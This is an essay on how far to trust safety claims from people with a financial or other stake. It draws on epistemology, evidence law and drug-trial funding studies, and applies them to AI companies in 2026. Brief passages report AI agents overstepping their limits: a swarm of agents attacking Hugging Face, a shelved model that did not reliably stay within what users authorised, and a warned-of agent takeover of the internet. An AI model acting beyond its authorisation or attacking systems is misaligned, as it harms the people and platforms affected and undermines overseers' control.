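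Interests are often the easiest of the five to check, because journals print them and newspapers report them. Goldman thinks that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person becomes much less credible relative to the other. The comparison is less helpful if both have something to gain, for example if the cardiologist earns fees from lawyers who are suing the company. Goldman also warns that a bias can spread through a whole field. If most researchers who study this type of pill depend on the same few companies, their agreement is weaker evidence for the patient, and so are their opinions of one another. The other four still matter, though people may skip them because interests are so easy to find.

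The interested party may also be the best informed. The company's scientists probably know more about the pill than anyone else. Linda Zagzebski, another American philosopher, argues that an authority's word should replace a hearer's own reasons on the subject. Jennifer Lackey objects that a man could then justifiably believe his generally reliable pastor's claim that women are inferior to men. Lackey would add the authority's word to the hearer's other reasons, which is safer when the authority is selling something. A doctor who has seen three of her patients collapse on the pill should still count those cases as evidence, even though the company's scientists know more pharmacology than she does.

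### Battaly's argument

So far this report has treated a speaker's financial interest as a warning sign. In *Attacking Character*, Heather Battaly (2010) tries to explain what has to be wrong with a speaker before her word is no longer enough to justify belief. She uses virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the qualities of good thinkers, and combines two accounts of those qualities. For reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa, intellectual virtues are faculties and skills that produce more true beliefs than false ones, such as good eyesight or the ability to read a CT scan. For responsibilists such as Zagzebski, they are acquired character traits that involve caring about the truth, such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage.

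Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. We get much of our knowledge from what other people tell us.
2. A speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it.
3. Knowledge requires intellectual virtue, or at least doing what an intellectually virtuous person would do.
4. So a speaker who falls short in the relevant way does not know what she claims to know, and has no knowledge to pass on.
5. So if we discover this about her, we should not believe her claim "solely on her say-so".

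Battaly thinks that simple knowledge, such as knowing that there is a page in front of you, requires only working faculties. Knowing that a patient has a bacterial infection requires an inquiry in which you act as a virtuous thinker would, for instance by running tests and considering other diagnoses. She doesn't think it requires a fully open-minded character, because many people know such things and few have that character. Nor does it require good motives. She thinks James Watson and Francis Crick plainly came to know the structure of DNA, although they wanted fame and a Nobel Prize. In her example of a bad inquiry, Dr. S insists that a patient has a bacterial infection and ignores both the negative tests and her colleagues' disagreement, so we should not take her word for the diagnosis.

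The second step is controversial. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher, Stella, who accurately teaches her class about human evolution from good textbooks but does not believe it. Her pupils seem to learn something that Stella does not know. A company spokesman who privately doubts the pill but accurately reads out a sound result would be doing the same. Some philosophers have amended the principle so that only the first speaker in the chain has to know, though Lackey disputes that too. Her case does little to weaken Battaly's advice, because if we learn that a speaker made no proper inquiry, we still need some reason to think that someone earlier in the chain did.

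Battaly also goes too far in saying that a claim from somebody who failed to inquire properly is unlikely to be true. If nine in ten patients with certain symptoms have an infection, a lazy doctor who always diagnoses it will usually be right. But then that rate supports the diagnosis, and the doctor's word adds nothing.

Her conclusion covers only the speaker's word. She would not want us to dismiss the claim itself, since we can learn even from an unreliable speaker. In an example she adapts from Edward Craig, a witness regularly mistakes red for green and green for red. If he says a red car left the scene of a crime, a listener who knows about his eyesight can work out that it was green. Someone who knew how far a company's reports usually err in its favour could correct for that, though much less exactly.

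### A careful employee with shares

Battaly adds a condition that is very important for financial interests. Criticising a speaker's intellectual motives is legitimate only if those motives prevent her from doing what an intellectually virtuous person would do. Battaly gives the example of a student who considers other points of view in her essays only to get a good grade, and perhaps money from a website that pays for good grades. Her motive is irrelevant as long as she really does consider them.

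Suppose Priya, a doctor at the company, decides which side effects in the pill trial count as serious. She holds company shares worth a year's salary and hopes they will go up. She reads every patient's file, writes down her reasons, asks a colleague when she is unsure, and does not know which patients took the pill. On Battaly's condition, her shares are no reason to doubt her classifications. This seems right, since she couldn't favour the pill even if she wanted to.

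Now suppose she does know who took the pill. She is just as conscientious, but four patients on the pill are close calls, and she decides that none of their side effects was quite serious. If she had decided the other way on all four, the article would have reported 35 serious side effects on the pill instead of 31, against 29 on the placebo. She read the files and considered both answers, but her shares may have made one answer look slightly better. Battaly could say that a virtuous person would have decided differently, but even a virtuous person might have decided a close call either way. So Battaly's condition works well for plain carelessness but less well for small biases in judgment.

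Priya's incentives also differ from those of Watson and Crick and of the student. Watson and Crick's ambition gave them a reason to be careful, since they were unlikely to win a Nobel Prize for the wrong structure. The professor rewards the student for considering other views. Priya's shares go up if investors believe the pill is safe, even if it isn't, although a false reassurance could seriously harm the company later.

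The doctor reading the article did not see Priya at work. She knows about Priya's care only from the company, so that too is testimony from an interested source. Unlike a supervisor who watched Priya classify the files, the doctor can't ignore the shares, because they bear on whether the careful work happened as described. She can reasonably ask for evidence of that work, such as Priya's notes and proof that nobody told Priya who took the pill. She can't reasonably conclude from the shares that Priya did the work badly. Rivera-Novoa (2022) takes a compatible view in *Ad hominem arguments and virtue epistemology*. He accepts some circumstantial ad hominems as inductive arguments, but only if they fairly point to an intellectual failing, and owning shares is not one.

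Vouching for Priya would not be enough to justify believing a company's report either, because the report has many authors. Philosophers who study group testimony discuss a 2002 report by the UN Population Commission, which had 47 members. If different researchers had studied North, Central and South America without sharing their findings, the report could make a combined statement about all three that no member had believed before reading it. A trial report or a system card can be like this. Priya may know that she classified the side effects properly without knowing whether the company ran another trial and never published it.

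### Trusting too much and too little

Battaly thinks hearers have virtues and vices too. In an example of Lackey's, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower, and gets perfect ones. Lackey says Morris now knows the way. Battaly replies that he doesn't know it if he would have believed an obvious liar just as readily. She thinks a good hearer can tell fairly reliably whom to believe, and stops relying on a speaker's word alone after discovering that the speaker is unreliable or did not inquire properly.

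She takes this idea from Miranda Fricker, who worries more about the opposite mistake of trusting too few speakers. Fricker argues that people often make this mistake because they have absorbed prejudices about race and gender that make some speakers seem less competent than they are. Distrust of companies is different because companies have sometimes earned it. But a cynic who disbelieves everything a drug company publishes resembles another of Lackey's characters, Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe him whatever the evidence. Quinn therefore does not gain knowledge even when Kevin tells him the truth. The cynic's disbelief is equally unresponsive to evidence, since he would still reject the company's figures if it released its patient records and a hostile expert confirmed them.

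Vigilance falls between the two. It means looking for signs that a speaker is dishonest or mistaken, and changing one's mind when they turn up. Some philosophers cite findings in social psychology that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false, though others read the evidence differently. This dispute matters less for a written safety report, because the reader has no tone of voice or nervous glances to judge. The doctor has to rely on checks such as comparing the article with the trial's original plan. According to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, people also learn different warning signs as they grow up. This may be why one reader stops at the words "funded by the manufacturer" and another hardly notices them.

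### Why courts stopped excluding interested witnesses

To prevent perjury, English courts once barred anyone with a direct financial stake in the outcome of a case from testifying in it, and American courts inherited the rule. It excluded even the two parties, who often knew most about what had happened. A stake of a few shillings could disqualify an honest witness. But a father could testify for his son, because affection did not count as a financial interest.

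Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, attacked the rule barring interested witnesses from testifying in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He argued that almost every witness has some interest, that interests vary widely in strength, and that many interested witnesses tell the truth anyway. If a court refuses to hear them, the side with the better case may lose for lack of evidence, whereas a court that hears them and knows about their interest can allow for it. Parliament ended the bar for most witnesses in 1843 and for the parties to most civil cases in 1851, and American states passed similar laws from the 1840s onwards. Courts now generally hear interested witnesses and consider their interest when deciding how far to believe them.

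This supports discounting interested testimony rather than setting it aside, but it worked partly because courts can question witnesses and demand documents. Michael Graham (1977), in *Impeaching the Professional Expert Witness by a Showing of Financial Interest*, doubts that even these powers are enough for paid experts. He says American lawyers can easily find an expert to support nearly anything, and the US Supreme Court made much the same complaint in 1858. Under the federal rules he describes, experts can give an opinion without first disclosing the facts behind it, so the other side's lawyer has to bring out the weaknesses in cross-examination. Graham wants lawyers to have broad freedom to ask about an expert's earnings, but he also quotes a critic who thinks it absurd to suppose that juries can detect a fraud. If the critic is right, disclosing an interest may not enable people to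 allow for it properly.

Graham also describes a malpractice case in which access to documents let a patient discover something that a lecture on the hospital's motives would not have revealed. The woman's breathing and heart stopped as she gave birth, and she sued, claiming that nobody had monitored her adequately. Copies of her hospital records showed close monitoring. Then her side obtained her baby's charts, which contained a carbon copy of her delivery room record, and found that someone had made significant changes to her own chart.

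Some American states still keep part of the old bar through "dead man's statutes," which stop people with a financial interest from testifying about certain dealings with someone who has died, on the reasoning that the dead person cannot contradict them. The doctor reading the company's article is in a position between this and an ordinary trial. Other researchers can contradict the company, but few of them have seen its records, and nobody has made its scientists answer questions under oath. She has good reason to give the article some weight, but less than if a hostile lawyer had questioned Priya for a day using the patient files.

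## Working out which way the money pulls

Courts let interested witnesses testify and then take their interests into account. To treat a safety claim the same way, a reader has to work out what the interests are, and "the company wants to make money" is too crude an answer. The maker of the blood pressure pill earns more if doctors believe its article, but it could lose a lot of money if the article is wrong and somebody finds out.

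### Mapping the interests

Writing down the exact claim helps because a company can have different interests in two sentences of the same article. A pill's maker gains if doctors believe its claim that serious side effects were no more common than with a placebo, but it loses some sales if they believe its warning that people with kidney disease should not take the pill.

The next step is to list who gains or loses if people believe the claim, how much, and when. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines in the UK, has categories that make a useful checklist. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, NICE separates payments to a person from payments to that person's department, and ties to the product or its maker from ties to the wider industry. It also has a category for interests that don't involve money, such as having publicly taken a side.

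For the claim that the pill causes no more serious side effects than a placebo, the list might look like this:

| Who | Effect if people believe the claim | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Gains sales | Very large | Sales start at once, but lawsuits over a false claim may take years |
| Priya, who classified the side effects | Her shares rise | About a year's salary | Until she sells |
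| The maker of a rival pill | Loses sales | Large | At once |
| The cardiologist paid by lawyers suing the company | May lose work | Her fees | Until the case ends |
| Patients | Gain only if the claim is true | Their health | From the first dose, possibly for life |

Only the patients have a stake that depends entirely on whether the claim is true. The timing of a stake is easy to neglect. If an executive's bonus depends on this year's sales, he gains from a false reassurance even if it ruins the company in eight years, because he may have left by then.

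### What pulls towards accuracy

Companies also have financial reasons to tell the truth. Suppose that hiding a side effect would earn the pill's maker an extra $1 billion, and that getting caught would cost it $3 billion in damages and lost business. On average, the company would profit from hiding it if the chance of getting caught were below one in three. So the threat of lawsuits makes the company's word more believable only if somebody is likely to trace the harm to the pill. A rash that appears within an hour is much easier to trace than a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients.

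Liability also has a ceiling, because a company can't pay more than it owns. This matters for the worst harms people fear from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay that much, so the prospect of liability would deter them less than it should.

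Reputation likewise protects buyers only from faults they will eventually notice. Repeat dealings also discourage lying, especially when there are many of them. A company that expects to bring ten more drugs to the same regulator has much more to lose from one lie than a company with a single product whose owners hope to sell the business next year.

### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker if people believe it. American federal courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Historians reason similarly. Many scholars of early Christianity think that John the Baptist baptised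 Jesus, partly because the gospel writers had no reason to invent a scene that made Jesus look like John's follower.

The argument works only if the speaker knew at the time that the statement would hurt them, and historians can misjudge what would have embarrassed an ancient writer. An honest admission also adds little credibility to the statements around it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's car, and he told investigators that he was carrying it for Williamson. Admitting that he had the drugs was against his interest, but naming Williamson might have earned him a lighter sentence. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the self-incriminating parts of a confession. By the same reasoning, a company's admission that its pill causes headaches gives the doctor good reason to believe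 that it does, but little extra reason to believe that the pill doesn't cause strokes.

Some admissions do the speaker no financial harm, and some even protect the speaker. A drug company's printed warning about headaches can help it in court if a patient later sues over them. The documents a company files before selling shares to the public can offer similar protection. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* quotes John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, on the documents Anthropic had to file. He says that once the regulator signs off on the risks a company discloses, the disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Alarming language in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the directors are worried.

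Acts can be more convincing than words, but the cost of an act proves little by itself, since companies also spend heavily on advertising. A costly act is evidence that a company believes its own warning only if it would have been less willing to pay without that belief. If the pill's maker stops selling for six months to investigate reports of strokes, it gives up revenue that it would rather keep if it thought the reports were baseless. A two-week pause while its factory is closed for repairs anyway isn't evidence of this kind, because the company gives up no revenue by announcing it.

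In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company no longer planned to list its shares that year because, with "everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment. The announcement gave up little, since OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before the following year. Hindustan Times took the remark as a dig at Anthropic, which was about to list.

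### When a warning of danger also pays

A company that calls its own product dangerous usually loses sales, but it may gain from saying that the whole industry's products are dangerous, especially if customers think of it as the careful one. A warning can also advertise how powerful the technology is, attract investors, or lead to rules that rivals find harder to meet. A drug maker that also sells heart monitors could profit from announcing that every drug of a certain type requires heart monitoring, so the announcement wouldn't count as a statement against interest.

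In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company or industry instead of the public. Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

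Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei published a rebuttal a week later and that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Agreeing with the administration doesn't answer a charge about start-ups. The text of the rules is better evidence. SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed, puts its heaviest duties only on AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a start-up escapes most of them. That counts against Sacks's claim, although a law like this could still burden a large rival trying to catch up.

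Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and people who invest in young AI companies tend to gain from lighter rules. These financial interests don't prove his charge or Anthropic's warnings false.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in the evaluators.

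Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal that was nowhere near enough. In support of the self-interested reading, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to list its shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. The investor Michael Burry, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, argued that slowing down benefits the leaders when "competition is coming up fast", and that talk of danger could be useful hype before a share sale. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage. He also acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult; competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less.

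On the sincere reading, Amodei said what he believed at an awkward time. Hindustan Times reported that the essay might force the banks handling the share sale to lower the price or postpone the sale. Ojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and again once Anthropic was leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This record makes it unlikely that he invented the worry to protect a lead, but it is weaker evidence on whether the lead influenced his choice of remedy.

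Karpf's newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), suggests a test of how worried Amodei was, noting that he was "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". This isn't a very good test, because Altman passed it without giving anything up, and cancelling a share sale would not make any model safer, though it would spare the company some pressure from shareholders. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, suggested a more direct test. He said that if the leading companies thought superintelligence was dangerous, the easiest solution was for them to agree not to build it.

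Anthropic did a small part of this in November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, but the rise shows little about what the delay cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, which forces index funds to buy it. The prospectus of 26 October had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

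Outsiders also can't see how much progress Anthropic lost through the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, which UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year when, by Amodei's account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because events force it to.

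The laws Amodei asked for in November are more informative. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in many areas, and he wants companies that obey the safety rules to stay liable for harm they cause by carelessness. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally ask for protection from lawsuits and a single lenient national standard. On this evidence, Amodei probably believes his warnings, and he favours remedies his company can easily afford.

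Three kinds of evidence could change that assessment. Lobbying records would show whether Anthropic asks for the same laws in private. Dated internal plans would show how long the delay really was. The best test would be whether Anthropic kept to the delay if a competitor released a clearly better model in December, because it would then lose customers by waiting. Even if Amodei is sincere, he could still be wrong about the danger.

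### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's decision in the same month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra could also have been self-interested. Its agents had already caused a string of incidents, and another after release would have brought lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI had other models to sell, and it later published a system card for GPT-6.2, so it may have lost only a few months of sales from one product. Withholding a model can also make it sound impressive.

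But OpenAI's stated reason, that the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, was a poor advertisement. Businesses might be intrigued by a model that is too clever to release, but few would want one that exceeds its instructions. Outsiders can also see that a product hasn't been released, whereas they can't see that a training run has been delayed.

The two readings overlap here, because a company that fears lawsuits over an unsafe model has a selfish reason to hold it back, which is how liability should work. Evidence that OpenAI set the bar before it saw the test results would favour the sincere reading, as would evidence that it restricted its own staff's use of the model or that GPT-6.2 did better on the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If OpenAI kept using the shelved model freely inside the company, fear of bad publicity would explain the decision better than worry that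 the model was unsafe.

### The interests of critics

Critics have interests too, so the same procedure applies to them. A rival gains when customers distrust the company it criticises. Rival countries can also gain. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. An investor such as Burry can bet on share prices falling, so a reader would want to know what he owned when he spoke.

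Auditors who depend on the companies they check have a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Auditors who earned a bonus for every fault they found would have the opposite incentive, and Kalkar and colleagues would forbid that too. They work for evaluation organisations and argue that independent evaluation should extend well beyond the leading AI companies. That could bring such organisations more work, but readers can check what happened to the rating agencies without trusting Kalkar and colleagues.

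An insurer's interest can change direction over time. Before it sells a drug company a policy against lawsuits over a pill, it wants an accurate estimate of the risk, because it will lose money on claims if its estimate is too low and lose the customer to another insurer if it is too high. Once a patient sues, the insurer gains if the court decides that the pill was harmless. Its calculations from before the sale are therefore better evidence than what its lawyers say afterwards.

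A patient who sues over a pill gains if people think it is dangerous, and so do her lawyers and the experts they pay. Yet her lawsuit may uncover company records that nobody else could have obtained, and those records are evidence whatever her motive.

Campaign groups that depend on donors may raise more money from an alarming report than a reassuring one, and may lose their purpose if a danger turns out to be small. But false alarms can damage their credibility with journalists and lawmakers. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared shortly before Anthropic's listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The coalition's members don't profit from selling a competing model, but a reader should still ask which practices they object to and whether anyone else can confirm those practices.

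Individual critics are sometimes the most convincing because they give something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Leaving a job at a company that is about to list its shares is expensive, so his concerns are more likely to be sincere, though public attention may be some compensation.

### Careers, beliefs and loyalties

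In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled in favour of Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. He considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the other side's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to research on the subject. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) uses the case to introduce a dispute about whether such commitments are conflicts of interest.

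Bero and Grundy think that most non-financial interests do not create conflicts of interest, and they offer three rules of thumb for telling the two apart. A person could in theory get rid of a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares, but a scientist can't get rid of her training. A conflict also biases people in a consistent direction, while a scientist who wants to be famous can look for fame on either side of a question. Finally, a sponsor can influence a whole field, as Coca-Cola did by funding obesity research that focused on exercise and left out diet. Bero and Grundy accept, however, that close personal relationships can create conflicts.

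They also worry about how institutions use the broader definition. They cite an analysis of experts the US Food and Drug Administration kept off its advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had not excluded anyone for supporting a drug or device.

Others count more than money as a conflict of interest. The World Association of Medical Editors, in *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, includes friendships, rivalries, political or religious beliefs, and "intellectual passion", the tendency to favour a position one has already taken. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* gives the example of a journal reviewer who is the author's close friend or bitter rival, and a more disputed example of an author who helps lead a campaign on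 the subject of the research. *Beyond Money* criticises the official rules for American medical researchers and British doctors for dealing only with finances. *Understanding “interests”* says researchers have studied the effects of non-financial conflicts less than those of financial ones, but that evidence of harm is growing. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, Marc Rodwin would follow the law and speak of incentives and conflicting loyalties, which avoids counting every opinion as a conflict.

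Bero and Grundy's rules suit an institution deciding what to regulate better than a reader judging a single report. A researcher can resign from a campaign group as easily as she can sell shares. Before she has published anything, she might become famous by arguing either side of a question, but once she has spent ten years saying that the pill is dangerous, anyone can predict which answer she would prefer. Beliefs can also spread through a field if rich donors pay for research that agrees with them, as the Pioneer Fund did. Bero and Grundy are right, though, that a list including everyone's training and opinions would be useless. A reader should record a non-financial interest only if it clearly favours one answer to the question at hand.

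Amodei has a personal reason to want faster AI progress. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he writes that this makes him feel the urgency of AI's medical benefits personally. He mentions this in the essay where he asks the industry to slow down.

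## How much industry funding shifts trial results

Since the 1980s, researchers have compared company-funded trials with other trials to measure how much funding usually changes the results. This sponsorship effect is the difference in a product's reported performance that is due to who paid for the study.

*Source of funding and outcome of clinical trials* (Davidson, 1986) was one of the first studies to compare trial results by funding source. Two reviews published in 2003 found that company-funded studies favoured the company's product more often than other studies did. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) covered drug-company funding and also examined whether company trials used different methods. The other review, by Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), covered financial conflicts in biomedical research.

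### The 2017 Cochrane review

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. The 2017 edition of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* brings together 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

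The reviewers give their main results as risk ratios. If 40 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means about 51 of every 100 company trials do.

| How often, in industry studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
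| Harms results favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

Company trials had good blinding more often than other trials, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers found no difference in how the trials randomised patients or followed them up, or in whether they reported the outcomes they had planned to. A reader who checks a company trial against the usual list of quality questions will therefore often find nothing wrong with it. However, conclusions matched the results less often in industry studies. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary of the previous edition, gives the example of corticosteroids, which industry studies were more likely to call safe.

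The third row of the table, on harms, matters most for a safety claim, but its evidence is the weakest. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions, and very low for harms. The interval for harms runs from about a third less often to nearly three times as often. Cochrane's summary calls the harms results "similar", but four papers with an interval that wide can't show whether they are similar or different. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* makes a stronger claim, citing the earlier edition, which covered 48 papers, for the finding that industry studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 update doesn't support stating this so firmly.

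The reviewers also have a stake in the subject, since all of them had worked on earlier editions of the review or on studies included in it. This is a small worry, because two people assessed each paper separately and the efficacy result is based on 25 papers.

### Better drugs and weaker comparators

The reviewers concluded that manufacturer sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. Their figures don't quite show that, because company and independent trials often test different things. The gap might come from what they test rather than who paid, a problem statisticians call confounding.

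Companies may get better results because they test better drugs. A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, and a company is unlikely to spend that much on a drug it expects to fail, while a university might be willing to study one that will probably fail. Companies may also choose weaker comparators, such as testing a painkiller against a placebo rather than against ibuprofen, which is harder to beat.

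*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* shows how this could happen. The main result was positive in 85% of the industry-funded trials and 67% of the others, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap was 14 points among trials with an active comparator and 9 points among those with a placebo or no comparator. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it. That fits the objection, but splitting the trials also leaves fewer in each group, which makes any real gap harder to detect.

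How much the objection matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A company isn't misleading anyone if it funds trials only of good drugs. But if it compares its pill with a weak competing drug, it may mislead a doctor choosing among the available drugs, even if every figure is accurate. A doctor who only wants to know whether the pill beats a placebo needs to know whether the same trial would have come out differently under a different funder.

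### The same drugs under different funders

Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, answered the objection in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) by comparing trials of the same drugs. Oostrom collected 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Many pairs of drugs appear in several of these trials with different funders.

For example, the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Both drugs were the same in every trial, so Wyeth can't have got this result by testing a better drug or choosing a weaker comparator. Three trials are too few to prove much, though, so Oostrom looked at every pair of drugs for which the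 funding varied.

Oostrom compared trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, with and without its maker's involvement. When the maker was involved, an average of 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, against 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two advantages, or 14 points. Subtracting the placebo group's result matters because patients in some trials do better whatever they take. The effect favoured the sponsor in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that Oostrom compared this way.

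To get one overall figure, she fitted an equation of this form to all the groups of patients in the trials:

*y = α + βS + G + γX + ε*

Here *y* is how well a group did compared with the placebo group, or with the least effective group if there was no placebo. *S* is 1 if the drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 if it wasn't, and *β* is the sponsorship effect. *G* is a separate term for each drug in each pairing, so that trials of Effexor against Prozac are compared only with other trials of Effexor against Prozac. *X* covers the year of publication and the rating scale, *α* is a constant, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder.

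Oostrom estimates that *β*, the effect of having the maker involved, is 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average group's advantage of 0.35. Her standard deviation measures how much results vary between groups of patients across the trials, rather than between individual patients, as it often does in medical papers. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to do significantly better than the others in the trial (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to come first (the average was 39%).

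She found that the confounding objection was partly right. Companies did pay for trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, so earlier comparisons had mixed the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship. But sponsorship still had a large effect when she compared trials of the same two drugs.

Oostrom found an effect of 0.16 when she compared industry trials with independent ones, and 0.25 when she compared industry trials only with each other, where the maker of one drug might fund one trial and the maker of its rival the next. The larger effect makes the financial explanation more convincing, because if money shifts results, rival companies should shift them in opposite directions, while an independent funder favours neither drug.

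The estimate varies with the method. Company trials tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect to 0.14. Giving more weight to trials with more patients reduced it to 0.10, about a third of the average advantage. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant, so most of the evidence comes from antidepressants. Staff in these trials measure improvement by observing and scoring patients, which leaves more room for judgment than a blood pressure reading does.

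### Trials that nobody published

Oostrom then looked for the cause. Companies can bias a trial through its design, but she estimated that the features she could measure, including the dose, the length of the trial and the patients' age and initial severity, explained only 4% of the effect. The interval around that estimate extends to 45%, and she had no data on some other features, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

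Selective reporting explained much more. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Results for sponsored drugs were 15 percentage points more likely to be published if they were one standard deviation better. For other drugs the difference was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

The unpublished trials she could see were probably only some of those that existed. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010, her data contained results for just 23%, or roughly one in four. She therefore worked out how much the sponsorship effect would shrink under three assumptions:

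- If the only missing trials were the 77 she had found, the effect would fall by about 20%.
- If each of those 77 stood for four similar trials, it would fall by about 50%.
- If every trial in her data, published or not, was one of four, and the missing ones resembled the 77, it would fall by about 90%.

Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the last figure depends on a lot of guesswork. It applies a rate from 2006 to 2010 to trials from as far back as the 1970s, and some of the missing trials may have ended early for ordinary reasons. Still, selective publication probably accounts for a large part of the effect. That would also explain why Cochrane's quality checks found so little wrong with company trials, since examining published trials can't reveal the missing ones.

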